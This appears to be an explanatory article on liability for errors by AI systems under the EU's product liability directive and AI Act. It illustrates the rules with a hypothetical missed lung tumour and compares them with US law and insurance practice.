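A known error rate helps a manufacturer more when the court is deciding whether the product is defective than when it is considering defences. If the court decides that people cannot expect a lower rate, the product is not defective and the manufacturer needs no defence.

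### National differences

Countries may keep existing laws that deny manufacturers this defence. They may also introduce new ones for specific types of product, if the laws are proportionate and serve a public interest such as health. A country has to notify the European Commission of a new law and wait up to six months for its opinion. According to Reed Smith, Finland will continue to exclude the defence altogether, Hungary will limit it for medicines, and Germany will keep it except for genetically engineered products.

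A directive takes effect mainly through national laws, and many countries are late. By Reed Smith's count in summer 2026, Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had adopted their laws, 12 countries had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and five had made no known progress. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to the governing coalition's press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). That makes at least four of the 27 countries by early December. Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament as of 4 December, Januschewsky reports.

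Injured people cannot rely on a directive directly against a private company. Until their country passes a law implementing the directive, courts must apply the old law and interpret it in line with the directive as far as the old law's wording allows.

### What the AI Act adds

The directive applies after someone has suffered harm. The EU's AI Act of 2024 imposes duties on developers of high-risk systems both before and after release. These include many systems that are safety components of regulated products, as well as systems used for purposes such as hiring or law enforcement.

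Article 9 requires the developer to manage risk continuously. The developer must identify known and foreseeable risks, remove or reduce them through design as far as technically feasible, add protective measures for those it cannot remove, and inform users about the rest. It must judge the residual risk of each hazard, and of all hazards together, to be acceptable, and an authority or outside assessor may check that judgement. Like the standards for self-driving cars, the Act sets no numerical limit for acceptable risk.

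Article 9 also requires tests against metrics and probability thresholds that the developer has set in advance. A probability threshold only makes sense if some errors will remain.

Article 15 requires a system's accuracy to be appropriate to its purpose and the developer to declare that accuracy in the instructions. Systems that keep learning need safeguards against feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. An overall accuracy figure can hide large differences between groups, so a developer could declare a correct figure that is a poor guide to the system's accuracy for a particular patient.

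These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start for many systems in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them:

| Type of high-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Systems used for listed purposes, such as hiring, education and law enforcement | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

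The EU's reasons included delays in producing technical standards and setting up national authorities. A developer that follows an officially recognised standard can presume that it complies with the matching duty. Without one, it has to work out for itself how to measure "appropriate" accuracy. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that many of the standards and guidelines were still in development that summer.

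Most systems on the market before these dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, and so are new units of the same model. The duties for medical devices could change further. In December 2025 the Commission proposed regulating AI in these devices mainly through medical-device law (LexisNexis, *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden*, 2025), but the July 2026 law did not make this change.

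### A missed tumour under both laws

Suppose that in October 2028 a company starts selling a program in Germany that looks for lung tumours on chest scans. According to its instructions, the program misses 2% of tumours. In 2029 it marks a scan of a patient called Clara as clear, and the radiologist agrees after a quick look. Ten months later doctors find a tumour that was visible on the scan. Clara needs chemotherapy that she would have avoided with earlier surgery. The figures are invented, and the example assumes that the current dates and rules still apply.

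Clara cannot claim compensation under the AI Act, but she can complain to the supervisory authority, which can demand corrections and impose a fine. The company would have to show that it had identified missed tumours as a hazard, reduced them as far as feasible, tested against thresholds set in advance, and had good reasons to consider the remaining misses acceptable.

To get compensation, Clara has to show that the product was defective. Disclosure might show that the program misses more than the declared 2% of tumours. If hospitals using it recorded 400 tumours, it should have missed about eight. If it missed 20, or 5%, chance is a very unlikely explanation. Clara could then argue that people may expect a medical device to be as accurate as its maker declares.

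The average miss rate might also be accurate even though the rate is much higher for some patients. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 patients with tumours have scarred lungs, as Clara does. If the program misses six tumours in this group and 14 in the other 900 patients, it misses exactly 2% overall but 6% among patients like her. If the company had not examined this group or warned doctors about it, it may have broken the AI Act's rules on risk management. If it did, the court would presume a defect.

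Clara's case is hardest if the program misses 2% of tumours in every group. She can point out that its purpose is to prevent harm from undetected tumours, so any miss counts against it. She can also rely on the judgment about infected blood, in which the court held that the public could expect clean blood even though perfect screening was impossible.

The company can reply that nobody expects a medical test to find everything, and that radiologists without the program miss 6% of tumours. It can also show that a lower miss rate would mean more false alarms. Among 10,000 patients, 100 of whom have a tumour, the program misses two tumours and raises false alarms for 792 healthy patients, or 8% of them. A more sensitive setting would miss only one tumour but raise 1,980 false alarms. Finding one more tumour would therefore subject 1,188 more healthy people to further tests, some of which carry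 risks.

A court would probably side with the company in this last case, though the directive's wording does not settle it. Blood containing a virus differs from the blood patients are supposed to receive, but Clara's wrong result came from the same unaltered program as the correct ones. The court would therefore have to judge the program as a whole, and the program makes patients safer.

| Question | What Clara has to show | What the company can answer |
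|---|---|---|
| Damage | Her illness, treatment and lost income | The amount is too high |
| Defect | A rate above the declared one, a worse rate for patients like her, or a broken safety rule; if proof is too difficult, that a defect is likely | Its tests support the declared rate in every group, and no safer setting is reasonable |
| Causal link | Earlier detection would have spared her the chemotherapy, or this harm is typical of the defect | She would have needed it anyway |
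| State of knowledge | Nothing | Nobody could have discovered the defect, which is hard to argue about errors it declared |

The radiologist's mistake does not reduce what the company owes Clara, though the company may be able to recover part of the money from the hospital. If the program was not defective, Clara can still sue the hospital under national law, but would normally have to show that the radiologist was careless. If nobody was careless, she bears any loss that health insurance and social security do not cover.

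### Whether high-risk AI needs stricter liability

Legal scholars disagree about whether the law should leave people like Clara without compensation. In a 2025 study for the European Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, Andrea Bertolini recommends strict liability for high-risk AI, under which a single operator would compensate victims. Victims would then not have to prove a defect or work out which of several companies caused the harm. Philipp Hacker had earlier criticised the Commission's 2022 proposals on liability as half-hearted because they relied mainly on disclosure and narrow presumptions.

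Gerhard Wagner, writing about the same proposals, considered the reform of product liability a great advance but doubted that a separate directive for AI was needed yet. That directive would have made it easier to prove claims based on carelessness, including claims against businesses that use AI. The Commission withdrew it in 2025.

In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament reopened the argument by calling for a new liability law, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*. The Green member Kim van Sparrentak compared AI with a phone charger, saying that if one explodes, "we hold the manufacturer liable for damages". The centre-right member Arba Kokalari replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act.

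Neither argument quite fits the current law. The product liability directive already covers injuries caused by defective AI, as it does for other products, so a new law would matter mainly for financial loss, discrimination, and harm from systems that are not defective. The AI Act can prevent harm but does not provide compensation for it.

Strict liability for AI alone could also discourage hospitals from using the safer method. In Clara's example, the program misses two tumours in 100 and radiologists miss six. If a hospital had to compensate patients for every miss by the program but only for careless misses by radiologists, and one of the six was careless, it would pay twice as much when it used the program. A fund that compensates patients for missed diagnoses whatever the cause would avoid this, but taxpayers or hospitals would have to pay for it.

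### The same patient in the United States

Most American product law comes from the states. Many state courts follow a 1998 summary by the American Law Institute, under which a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risk. Clara would therefore need evidence, usually from an expert, that the company could reasonably have built a safer program. This rule is closer than the European one to a test of whether the company took reasonable care. Courts in some states also consider what consumers expect.

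American claimants already have broad access to defendants' documents, but whether American law treats software as a product is less certain. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI to proceed to the extent that they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas expressed in it.

The US Supreme Court ruled in 2008 that people cannot bring most state-law claims over medical devices that have passed the federal regulator's strictest review. Most AI diagnostic programs go through a lighter procedure, which leaves more room for such claims.

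### What insurers exclude and what they sell

Companies can insure themselves against product liability, so insurers also have to decide which errors to cover. In January 2026, Verisk, a firm that writes standard policy terms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions that let them refuse to pay for injuries or damage arising from generative AI under business policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion in 2025 for several types of professional and management policies, which applies to almost any use of AI.

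Other insurers sell cover for AI errors. The reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that can pay when a system performs worse than it did in an initial assessment. If a chatbot was right 95% of the time when the insurer assessed it and later falls to 85%, the policy may cover the resulting losses, but a single wrong answer would not be enough to trigger a payment.

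This suggests that insurers can price a stable error rate but worry about a sudden change. Suppose hospitals use Clara's program on 10,000 patients with tumours each year, and it misses 2% of the tumours, or about 200. If the misses are independent, the number will usually be between 172 and 228. If ten patients a year win €300,000 each, an insurer can expect to pay about €3 million a year.

If a faulty update raises the rate to 5% in every hospital at once, the program misses 500 tumours. A court that finds the updated version defective in one case may find it defective in all of them. If half of the patients win, the insurer owes €75 million. Insuring more hospitals would not spread this risk, because they all use the same program.

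German law used to cap a manufacturer's liability for injuries from identical products with the same defect at €85 million. The new directive no longer allows such caps. Reed Smith advises companies to check whether their insurance policies cover software, lost data and psychological injury. The Commission must report by December 2030 on whether product liability insurance is still available.
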